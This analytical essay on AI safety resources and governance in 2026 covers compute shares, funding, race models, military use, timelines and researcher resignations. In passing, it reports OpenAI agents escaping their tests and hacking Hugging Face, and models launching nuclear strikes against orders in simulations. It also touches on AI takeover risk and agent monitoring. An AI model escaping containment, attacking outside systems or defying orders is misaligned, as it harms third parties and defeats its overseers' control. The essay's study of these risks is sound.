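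Much of what followed the breach drew on earlier work. METR could investigate within weeks because it already knew how to test agents and had worked with the companies. It had reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports earlier in the year, so placing its staff inside the company was a fairly small step. Amodei took that idea from banking, where regulators sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Obernolte and Trahan's draft federal bill also dated from June, a month before the breach.

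The employees' statement probably didn't depend on the breach either. It is about automated research and does not mention the incident. More than a thousand people had signed within a week of OpenAI's admission, which suggests the organisers had been collecting names for some time. The breach gave them a larger audience, and it may explain why some reporters read the statement as a call for a slowdown.

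The event had more effect on people who had been able to ignore the problem. Basu describes a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is accurate, OpenAI had the information it needed and acted only after the damage became public. The accord also probably would not have included its clause on hacking without the incidents, and Amodei named the breach as one of the two things that had convinced him.

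Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 is a rough comparison. Leike made a similar accusation and was far more senior than Coxon, but OpenAI disbanded his team and no president called the industry to the White House. Coxon wrote seven weeks after the public learned that AI agents could escape and break into another company. But the two cases also differ in other ways, since models were far more capable by 2026 and an election was two months away.

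Kingdon's account of policy windows helps explain which requests succeeded. Outside evaluators, audits and incident reports were familiar, workable and cheap, and companies or the White House adopted some version of each within about three months. Nobody had a comparable design for slowing all frontier AI development at once, as the employees acknowledged when they asked the government to help invent the tools. Amodei's proposed speed limits were still an early outline in November. Even a finished design would need either the president, who opposes robust regulation, to change his mind or enough votes in Congress to override him.

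## How much money, computing power and staff safety work receives

Days after Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its computing power goes to safety. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their compute. According to Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, one reason Anthropic gave for measuring compute is that it is among the easiest inputs to AI research for an outsider to verify.

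### Anthropic's 6 per cent

From 13 to 20 July 2026, safety research took about 6 per cent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development, and about 12 per cent of the compute used for the part of that work that AI performed, according to a Chinese technology news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

Anthropic called the estimate conservative. The estimate excluded work that made models both safer and more capable, as well as the compute used to run safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests and answers. Without a strict rule like this, a company could relabel a lot of ordinary product work as safety.

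Anthropic also cautioned that the share does not measure its whole safety effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model. That is reasonable, since someone who spends a month reading transcripts for signs of deception uses hardly any compute. But a low share can also mean that safety researchers asked for compute and didn't get it, as Jan Leike's team at OpenAI said had happened to them. Anthropic could show whether this happened at Anthropic by publishing how much compute its safety teams requested.

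One week is a short sample, and a large training run starting that week would have lowered the share. Anthropic describes the measurements as prototypes and plans to let outside evaluators check them.

OpenAI's nearest equivalent is its estimate that monitoring uses compute equal to 20 per cent of the compute being monitored. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total compute it monitors. If that share were a tenth, monitoring would use about 2 per cent of the total.

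The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants companies to publish such figures regularly and have independent auditors verify them. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost any limit on AI research would need these disclosures, because a company could otherwise break the limit on unmonitored computers.

Auditors would need a definition of safety research that companies could not exploit. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count harmless work as capability research than miss capability research that is labeled as something else. If auditors took this approach, safety's share would look small partly because the definition of capability research was deliberately broad.

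### How the share depends on the denominator

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example of what a company might disclose. Capability research takes 64 per cent of its compute, other research (mainly safety) 4 per cent, customers 19 per cent and safety classifiers 4 per cent, and most of the rest is idle. Safety research then gets 4 per cent of all compute, or

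4 ÷ (64 + 4) = 5.9%

of research compute, which happens to be close to Anthropic's figure. Adding the classifiers would double the 4 per cent to 8.

Suppose all frontier AI companies divide their compute this way and together spend $200 billion a year on it, and total AI investment is $500 billion. These dollar amounts are invented. The next year, spending on safety research rises by half, while spending on research compute, spending on all compute and total AI investment each double.

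| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on safety research | $8 billion | $12 billion |
| Share of research compute | 8 ÷ 136 = 5.9% | 12 ÷ 272 = 4.4% |
| Share of all compute | 8 ÷ 200 = 4% | 12 ÷ 400 = 3% |
| Share of all AI investment | 8 ÷ 500 = 1.6% | 12 ÷ 1,000 = 1.2% |

A company could truthfully announce a 50 per cent increase in safety spending even if safety's share of spending had fallen by a quarter.

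Which of them has the stronger argument depends on what the money buys. A method for detecting deception may cost about the same to invent however many models the industry runs, so a fall in safety work's share of spending would do little harm. But the cost of monitoring rises with every action the monitored models take. If spending on monitoring grows by half while the models do twice as much, a lot of what they do will go unchecked.

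Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half. If so, their safety research would take up less than half as large a share of the world's AI compute as it does of their own. The worldwide share for safety would be higher if other users also do safety research.

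Even one company's total compute spending, against which safety spending could be compared, can be hard to establish. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, both used the company's share prospectus. Forlini reported planned spending of up to $567 billion, while Mowshowitz put compute commitments at roughly $800 billion.

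### Grants and government money

Private donors paid for much of the early safety research outside companies. The Centre for Effective Altruism put total 2017 spending on AI safety at about $9 million, and Toby Ord estimated in *The Precipice* that the figure for 2020 was between $10 million and $50 million. By 2024 a single foundation, Open Philanthropy, was spending about $50 million a year.

That last figure comes from Longterm Wiki's *Longtermist Funders*, which also reports that Open Philanthropy has given $336 million to AI safety since 2014, about 60 per cent of the field's outside funding. This would put the total at roughly

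$336 million ÷ 0.6 = $560 million.

The wiki rated its own profile of the foundation 55 out of 100, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic who studies the groups that warn about AI, arrived at a much higher total of more than $1 billion from a few donors, according to Fortune (2025). The donors include Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Weiss-Blatt's later funding map reaches $2.9 billion, but it mixes past grants with projected funding, so it does not show how much safety groups have received. Trump's adviser David Sacks cited Weiss-Blatt's research as evidence that the public's distrust of AI was manufactured. The research may well show that a small circle of donors pays for much of the advocacy, but not that the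 public would trust AI without it.

Government funding for AI safety is now on a similar scale to philanthropic funding. Britain planned to spend £66 million on its AI Security Institute in 2025/26, more than Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in 2024, and later added £120 million. Election spending is also comparable, with super PACs on the safety and populist side spending $44.4 million on the 2026 campaigns.

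The companies themselves probably spend far more than any of these. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with an adjusted operating margin of 11 per cent, which implies costs of about $15 billion. If research compute made up a third of those costs, which is only a guess, then 6 per cent of it would be

6% × $5 billion = $300 million

in three months, before paying anyone's salary. One company's compute bill for safety research could thus come close in a single quarter to everything Open Philanthropy has given the field since 2014. Tallies of grants leave this spending out, so they understate how much safety work there is and overstate how much donors influence it. But the company decides what its money is for, and a university researcher who wants to test an unwelcome idea can't apply for it.

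### Staff and publications

Money was only one of Open Philanthropy's constraints in the mid-2020s. Peter Favaloro, who makes grants for technical safety research there, wrote that the foundation had too few grantmakers and had struggled to hire more. When it looked for opportunities it was missing, it was also somewhat surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to start. Doubling the foundation's budget would not have doubled the research it funded, at least not quickly.

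Headcounts are hard to add up into a total for the field because organisations count different groups of people. Britain's institute lists more than 100 staff across the whole organisation, while OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company has disbanded, had about 25 people working on one problem. A company that counts its security engineers and the people who handle abuse reports will report a much larger safety staff than one that counts only alignment researchers. A headcount also gives a new graduate the same weight as a team leader. By August 2026 OpenAI had lost its head of ethics and several senior alignment staff, according to an Axios report that The Next Web cites. Replacing them with the same number of juniors would have left the total unchanged.

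AI is also taking over some of the work. Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 records of its agents' activity each week for a closer look, and people review only about 50 of them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has built an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. If such systems are good at safety research, a small team with plenty of compute may achieve more than a big team without it.

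The share of AI papers that deal with safety is an even weaker measure. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) describes how AI research has moved from universities to private laboratories, which have better access to data, compute and engineers. A company has commercial reasons to keep a better training method secret, but publishing a safety paper helps its reputation. Counting papers would therefore tend to overstate safety's share of AI research.

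### How safety funding depends on AI share prices

Many funders of safety work own stakes in the AI companies they worry about. Jaan Tallinn, who funds safety research, led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. OpenAI's foundation holds a large stake in OpenAI. AI company employees who donate to safety groups often have much of their wealth in their employer's shares.

The largest potential source of new money is Anthropic's seven co-founders, who have all pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares. EA Crux Project's *Frontier Lab Cost Structure* estimated that when Anthropic was worth $350 billion, shareholders sympathetic to effective altruism, a movement that tries to give where money does the most good, might eventually donate $25 billion to $70 billion, after allowing for the risk that some of it never arrives. If the estimate rose in proportion to the $2 trillion valuation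 that Anthropic has laid out a path to, it would be

$25 billion × (2,000 ÷ 350) ≈ $143 billion

at the low end and $400 billion at the high end. Nobody should budget for that. The pledges are to charity in general, so malaria nets might get more of the money than AI safety. The founders also have to be able to sell their shares. Anthropic applied to list on the Nasdaq stock exchange in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October.

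A crash would reverse all this. Donors would have less to give, and companies short of cash would look to cut research that brings in no revenue. Safety groups already lost funding on a smaller scale in 2022, when FTX collapsed and Bankman-Fried's philanthropy ended. But a crash would also leave companies with less money to train models, and perhaps less reason to hurry, so safety's share of spending could rise even as its budget fell. Government money is steadier. Britain's extra £120 million followed a run of security incidents, and ministers could have found the money even in a falling market.

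Dependence on AI wealth also creates conflicts of interest. Tallinn is the main funder of SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies' safety, and an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a critical newsletter article, compares this to an early investor in a drug company funding the institute that evaluates the drug. It also notes that SaferAI publishes no policy on disclosing conflicts, but concedes that the group's three downgrades suggest its ratings aren't simply favorable to the companies. Such donors would be hard to replace because people with no stake in AI have so far shown less interest in funding this work.

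### How much would be enough

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2024 that at least a third of AI research budgets should go to safety and ethical use. That is more than five times Anthropic's 6 per cent, though Anthropic's figure doesn't include salaries, which a research budget does.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, started from the value that American policymakers put on a life, about $10 million. Avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is then worth

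1% × $10 million = $100,000

per person, which is more than a year of the country's output per head. Spread over two decades, that could justify spending 5 per cent of GDP every year. The United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to reduce a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. The calculation shows what it would be worth paying to remove the risk. It does not show that anyone knows how to remove it at that price, and Favaloro's shortage of good projects suggests that the first extra billions would be hard to spend well.

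### Li Gan's model of moving compute to safety

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether extra compute for safety research should be taken from serving customers or from capability research, which makes models more powerful.

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models one company during the 18 months it takes to get from an AI that automates coding to one that outperforms top experts. The company starts by giving 50 per cent of its compute to capability research, 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to customers, and its total compute doubles every six months. The risk that people permanently lose control of AI has two parts. One builds up with every month that an AI of a given ability is in use, and the other comes with each gain in ability, however slowly the company makes it. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces both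 parts of the risk from then on.

More compute buys this knowledge at a diminishing rate. Half of the starting rate of learning needs no dedicated compute at all, and the other half grows with the square root of safety's share *s*:

learning speed = ½ + ½ × √(*s* ÷ 5%).

A regulator lets customers lose up to 11.5 per cent of the value they would have got from the models over the 18 months. That value also follows a square root, so if customers pay at a constant rate, they keep

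45% × (1 − 0.115)² = 35.2%

of the compute. Capability research keeps its 50 per cent, and safety gets the remaining 14.8 per cent. This nearly triples safety's compute, but the formula gives a learning speed only 1.36 times as high.

Spending more of the safety compute early works better, because knowledge gained early protects against more of the later danger. With that timing, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 per cent to 51 per cent, or from 25 per cent to 14 per cent if it starts lower. Among the policies Gan tested with this budget, also slowing capability research would lower either final probability by less than one percentage point.

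Taking a unit of compute from capability research removes 25 per cent more danger than taking it from customers, because safety researchers get more time before each new ability arrives. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research will free when it finishes. Gan finds that customers are the better source if they can use more than 63.5 per cent of all compute once capability research finishes. Below that share, some compute should come from capability research too.

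The answer also changes if capability research starts with more than about 64 per cent of the compute. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73 per cent of its compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers. If most of that is capability research, the model's headline result reverses for Anthropic, and the company should slow its own research before it takes compute from customers.

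Gan writes that these numbers "are not estimates". The 75 per cent and the 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan then set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the danger from 75 to 40 per cent. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a companion paper, calls that reading of the scenario a modelling assumption. The model therefore assumes that safety research works well.

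The two headline results show the same effect, since the extra safety research removes about half of the accumulated danger in both. The model adds up danger over time as a quantity *H* and converts it to a probability with 1 − e^(−*H*). A 75 per cent chance of catastrophe corresponds to an *H* of 1.39, and 51 per cent to 0.71. The other pair of probabilities corresponds to 0.29 and 0.15. The user of the model has to supply the amount of danger there would be without that research.

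Other assumptions matter too. In the baseline, the danger ends when the 18 months do, safety research never speeds up capability research, and rivals appear only as a deadline. The starting split may also flatter companies. Gan's 5 per cent is a share of all compute, so as a share of research compute it is

5 ÷ (50 + 5) = 9.1%,

half as much again as Anthropic reported. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, slowing capability research would remove less danger than taking the same compute from customers.

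Larsen and Dean would take the compute from capability research. In their example, capability research's share falls from 64 to 19 per cent, while other research's share rises from 4 to 11 per cent and customers' share rises the most, from 19 to 51 per cent. They estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable.

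## Arguments for and against pessimism about the window

A pessimist about the window thinks that safety work will lose its power to change AI before it has made AI safe. The argument has four premises:

1. Competition punishes any company that spends time or money on safety.
2. Military demand turns the government, which ought to be the referee, into a customer.
3. Little time remains.
4. Companies' promises weaken as the stakes rise.

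The cases from 2018 to 2026 give some support to all four arguments, but each could be broadly right and still leave safety work enough room to matter.

### A model of the race

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because falling behind is too damaging.

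*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had already modelled this idea mathematically, as a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

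A team gets 1 point if it builds a working AI and nothing if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival builds a working AI, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own safety. If there are *n* teams and none of them knows anybody's skill, including its own, they all choose

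*s* = µ ÷ (*e* × *n*),

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams, a maximum skill of 1 and an enmity of 1,

*s* = 1 ÷ (1 × 2) = 0.5,

so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

Suppose two teams both start with a safety level of 0.8. If one cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning is worth 0.8 to it, so it gains 0.008. Its AI also becomes 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster, but this matters only if it wins, which happens half the time, so it loses 0.005. The gain is larger, so the team cuts its safety. The other team reasons the same way, and both keep cutting until safety reaches 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal.

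More rivals make this worse. One team in five expects to win only a fifth of the time, so it has less to lose by being careless. Knowledge of skill also makes it worse, as the formulas show for the same maximum skill and enmity:

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 50% | 80% |
| Their own skill | 67% | 83% |
| Everybody's skill | 67% | 83% |

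A weak team that knows it is weak will probably lose anyway, so it gives up little by dropping its precautions. That brings its score closer to the stronger teams' scores, so they cut their own precautions too.

This result is awkward for safety advocates, who want companies to publish how fast they are progressing. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy also makes it harder for teams to trust each other enough to agree on limits.

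The model gives less reason for pessimism than its title suggests. If the enmity in the two-team example falls from 1 to 0.5, teams that don't know anyone's skill, including their own, choose complete safety, and the danger disappears. Doubling the maximum skill has the same effect, because a team then gains less by skimping on safety. Adding rivals can even reduce the danger when teams know their own skill and skill matters a lot, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

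The model also leaves out customers, courts and governments, and it includes only one race. In practice, AI companies sell new AI systems every few months, so a buyer who has had a bad experience with one can buy from another company.

### Microsoft's customers

Microsoft's history shows that customers can make a company spend on safety even when no law requires it, and also how that pressure fades. In 2001 two computer worms, Code Red and Nimda, spread through its server software, and the consultancy Gartner advised businesses hit by both to consider switching to other products. In January 2002 Bill Gates told staff to put fixing security ahead of adding features when they had to choose. Microsoft stopped most new work on Windows for about two months while thousands of developers took security training and searched the code for flaws. It later made security reviews a standard part of development.

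In 2023, hackers linked to China used a Microsoft signing key to forge log-ins and read email at 22 organisations, including the State and Commerce departments. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, reported in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the break-in and that its security culture needed an overhaul. The board reminded the company of Gates's memo and suggested that it again delay new features.

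The State Department discovered the break-in because it had paid Microsoft extra for more detailed logs, so at least one buyer did pay for safety. But customers who had not bought the logs could not see what the State Department saw, and Microsoft gave more of them the data only after a scandal forced it to.

The worms disrupted customers' own machines, so customers knew what had gone wrong and could threaten to leave. By 2023 the failure was almost invisible, and a government department could not easily replace its email system. AI companies' customers can switch more easily, as the Pentagon did when it moved most of its classified work off Claude in about half a year. Customers will probably reward a model that makes fewer mistakes in their own work, but they have less reason to pay for preventing harm to strangers. Hugging Face, the victim of OpenAI's escaped agents, had no say in how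 OpenAI ran its tests.

Still, the improvement at Microsoft lasted for years before it wore off. If the window is as short as pessimists think, a few years of customer pressure could cover most of it.

### When the government is a customer

The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic is the pessimist's best evidence that a government cannot both buy AI and restrain it. The usual reply is that armed forces need reliable equipment, because their own people may die if it fails.

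In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West (2025) of the AI Now Institute explain what taking that need seriously would involve. Engineers of weapons and power plants first need to know how much risk is acceptable. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped to invent risk analysis, suggested that nuclear power should expose nobody to more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. Engineers then have to show that a particular system stays within the limit in the conditions where people will use it. On one common scale, a protective device at the strictest level may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed, and one at the loosest level may fail once in ten.

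AI companies mostly test a general-purpose model by giving it sets of puzzles and looking for prompts that make it misbehave. A commander can't learn from either test how often the model will mistake an ambulance for a troop carrier in bad weather. Aviation regulators, by comparison, certify a specific aircraft design against specific requirements. Khlaaf and Myers West also object that companies have borrowed the term "safety case" for arguments that don't include an acceptable failure rate.

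Military testers could therefore be strong allies of safety work, if they are allowed to apply their own standards to AI. The record so far isn't encouraging. The Pentagon set up Task Force Lima to work out how to evaluate these models, but it looked at general capabilities and was then replaced by a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". The Navy's chief information officer had advised against operational use of commercial models, but by the end of 2025 the Pentagon was offering them to 3 million people for unclassified work. Sandia's engineers had a similar experience in the 1970s, when officers who cared a great deal about reliability still put off refits that would have made old weapons safer.

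Reliability is also only part of what safety advocates want. A model that profiles American citizens without error would pass every engineering test.

A better argument against pessimism is that the defence department is only one part of the government. A federal judge ruled that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic illegally, although an appeals court sided with the Pentagon in the parallel case. Members of Congress have also proposed letting the Commerce Department block dangerous models.

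Governments have also limited weapons that they badly wanted. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, recall a Cold War treaty that banned one Soviet missile but allowed another that looked identical from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. Nobody has a measurement like that for AI, and researchers who study the inside of models don't yet agree on what they find. But military commanders have a motive to look for one. Fujimoto and Benz describe simulated crises in which language models escalated conflicts unpredictably, and in one study some models launched nuclear strikes against orders.

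### How much time is left

Forecasts made in 2026 differ by more than twenty years. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November, the AI Futures Project's forecasters all judged that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed its development. Previously, the forecaster with the earliest date had given it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. The group's forecasters put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. Nextgov/FCW reported that Sentinel, another forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Forbes Australia reported that Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, said in a November lecture that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years.

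The Forecasting Research Institute got much later dates when it asked about AI that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have excellent records of prediction. Both dates are conditional on such AI arriving this century.

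Some of the gap comes from the question. AI could take over AI research long before it was a better judge, priest and headteacher than most people in those jobs. The institute also polled its panel in April and May, before the summer's incidents and before METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up. On the other hand, a group whose forecast moves by about two years in one update probably doesn't have a very stable way of forecasting. The group's main new evidence was an estimate that AI was speeding up research at one company. Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up of its own, according to Decrypt. But The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who was leading the lab by November after Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

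The disagreement matters because laws are slow to take effect. The EU's main duties on high-risk AI begin in December 2027, and most of the SAFE AI Act could not apply before mid-2028. If the AI Futures Project's dates are right, both would probably take effect after AI had taken over AI research. If the median expert is right, legislators have enough time to replace a failed law twice.

### Whether AI can do the safety research

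A short window might still be long enough if AI could do years of safety research in months. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues tested part of this idea in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026). AI agents working as researchers at Anthropic reduced ten measurable faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

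Those agents had a score to improve, but much of safety research is deciding what is worth measuring, and models are poor at that. For *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked which was better. The best model agreed with the experts 60 per cent of the time, against an estimated 77 per cent for humans. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models, two scored close to chance and the third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. With only 92 pairs, a few points either way could be luck, but the results give no sign that more capable models are better at this.

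AI can probably speed up safety research where people have already defined the problem. Capability research may benefit more, because a company that wants a better coding model can score every attempt automatically. No comparable score exists for whether a system more intelligent than its testers is deceiving them. It is also unclear whether the agents' methods, which succeeded on small models, work on large ones.

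### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem that makes any window hard to use. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early twentieth-century British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from the roads.

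Cars took decades to go from one stage to the other, but AI could do it in a few years and may already have. According to Dario Amodei, when campaigners asked for a pause in 2023, researchers had no models worth pausing to study. By the summer of 2026, escaped agents had shown what could go wrong, and the companies involved were preparing for some of the largest share sales in history.

Collingridge recommended making decisions that are easy to reverse once people learn more, rather than giving up on control. A company that offers a model through its own servers can withdraw it within hours, which is impossible once the weights are public. An agency that uses several suppliers can drop one of them. Neither precaution requires predicting which danger will matter, so both are useful even to people who disagree about the forecasts.

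### Promises and what they cost

Pessimists have been more accurate than optimists about whether AI companies keep their safety promises. Google deleted its pledge on weapons, OpenAI allowed itself to lower its safeguards to match a careless rival, and Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. Each company loosened its promise before or just as it became hard to keep.

But companies have kept less demanding promises and added new ones. Anthropic still has the safeguards it built under its old policy, and both it and OpenAI let outside evaluators see more in late 2026 than they did in 2023. State laws have also made it illegal for a large developer to ignore its own published framework. The premise seems to hold for promises to stop, but mostly not for promises to accept scrutiny.

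A company might be able to limit what it loses by stopping. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that a frontier company stop capability research on its own for a trial period, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody follows. It would lose at most the time the trial took. Irving thinks this would be easier to arrange than an agreement that each company will pause if the others do, because companies rarely act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals' intentions. But the company would face the same ambiguity at the end of the trial, when it had to decide whether a rival's vague expression of interest counted as following.

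### Whether pessimism fulfils itself

In the race model, teams cut safety partly because they expect the others to. If everyone in the industry believes the race cannot stop, that belief helps keep it going. Jacob Coxon told *Time* that former colleagues lived with "this atmosphere of almost resignation", taking the race for granted and trying to make their own part of it as safe as possible.

Pessimism may also make safety teams harder to staff by putting people off the work. *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* describes "doomer" as the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley and suggests that status influences how many talented people choose capability research over safety.

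Believing in cooperation doesn't create it, however. A company that trusts a careless rival falls behind. In 1946 Bernard Baruch offered to put American atomic weapons under international control, but the plan failed within a year. It failed partly because the American and Soviet governments distrusted each other, and both had real reasons to.

Fear of the technology can lead people to act, as it did Coxon and Benton, but fatalism about controlling it keeps them from acting. The evidence for fatalism is also weaker than the evidence for fear, since two of the leading companies accepted outside evaluators within months of the first serious accident.

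### Staying at the companies or leaving them

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, appealed to researchers to resign. He admitted that he had ignored warnings for years because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. He granted that people inside the companies have far more information and resources than outsiders, and said he was not judging those who stay. But he thought their safety work was not slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He did not expect governments to regulate in time.

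Bengio could also offer the people he was appealing to a place to work. He founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. His appeal was therefore partly an effort to recruit, though it may still be right.

Three weeks later, the blogger Scott Alexander argued against this kind of advice in *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026). SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the view that careful companies should stop and their staff should quit whatever anyone else does. Alexander would prefer a global pause, which he calls Plan A. If that fails, he wants a Plan C, in which the companies that take safety seriously would pause together for as long as their lead over the others lasted, use the time to study models on the brink of superintelligence, and release their own models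 just before a careless rival caught up. This plan needs excellent safety teams at the leading companies, and those teams would quit if they followed Bengio's advice.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replied that people need a very good reason to go on building something that might kill everyone, and that resigning while raising the alarm obviously works. The most damaging objection came from Vitalik Buterin, a donor to safety work. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, wrote that Plan C is in practice the same as the plan of people who just want to win, since both consist of accelerating because "we are the good guys". Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, reports that Alexander answered that he wanted bargaining to come first and accepted that the careful companies might fail to agree on a pause.

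That is a large concession, because Plan C depends on a company giving up its lead when that lead is most valuable, and Anthropic has already dropped an easier promise. But Alexander is right that a company whose safety staff have all left will probably keep building AI.

The Coxon case suggests that researchers who resign and those who stay need each other. Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings, but this time, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026), important people still at Anthropic publicly agreed. If Evan Hubinger had left a year earlier, the company could have dismissed Coxon's claims more easily.

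More people probably choose to work on safety inside the frontier companies than would be ideal. Douglas (2026) argues in *The Siren Song of the Inside Game* that careers and funding pull them there. Junior researchers hesitate to criticise these companies because they want mentors there. Once researchers join, their freedom also depends on their employer. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, whom OpenAI dismissed in October, wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that former colleagues were now afraid to work with outside experts in ways that had been normal a month before.

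Benton took a middle way by moving to METR. An embedded evaluator can see what employees see without depending on the company for a salary. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Apollo does this work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but it is correct about the timing. However, the company can still end the evaluator's access.

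### The case that safety advocates have too much influence

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, says that safety donors manufactured the American public's distrust of AI. Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks blamed "propaganda money" for a gap in opinion polls, in which 83 per cent of people in China but only 39 per cent in the United States thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, whose research Sacks cited, calls the movement "top down".

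People who hold this view can point to more than grants. Safety groups spent about one and a half times as much as the industry's side on the 2026 elections. Their ideas, and sometimes their wording, appear in three state laws, and their former colleagues run safety teams at the companies those laws regulate. A movement of a few thousand people has persuaded presidents and chief executives to discuss human extinction, using forecasts that nobody can check. Many safety advocates would object if another industry's donors had that much access.

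In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026), AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes that he thought it inevitable that the public would start to take safety seriously. But he complains that the views that reached most people were among the most extreme, because fear is the simplest story to tell.

The AI Now Institute makes a similar complaint from the opposite side of politics. Khlaaf and Myers West cite Starr's view that in a democracy, technical experts should only measure risks, and elected representatives should decide how much risk to accept. They accuse AI companies and safety organisations of taking over that decision. Worse, they argue, talk of existential risk and a race with China has helped to justify putting unreliable models into military systems. On this account, safety advocates have too much influence and have used it in ways that have made the world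 more dangerous.

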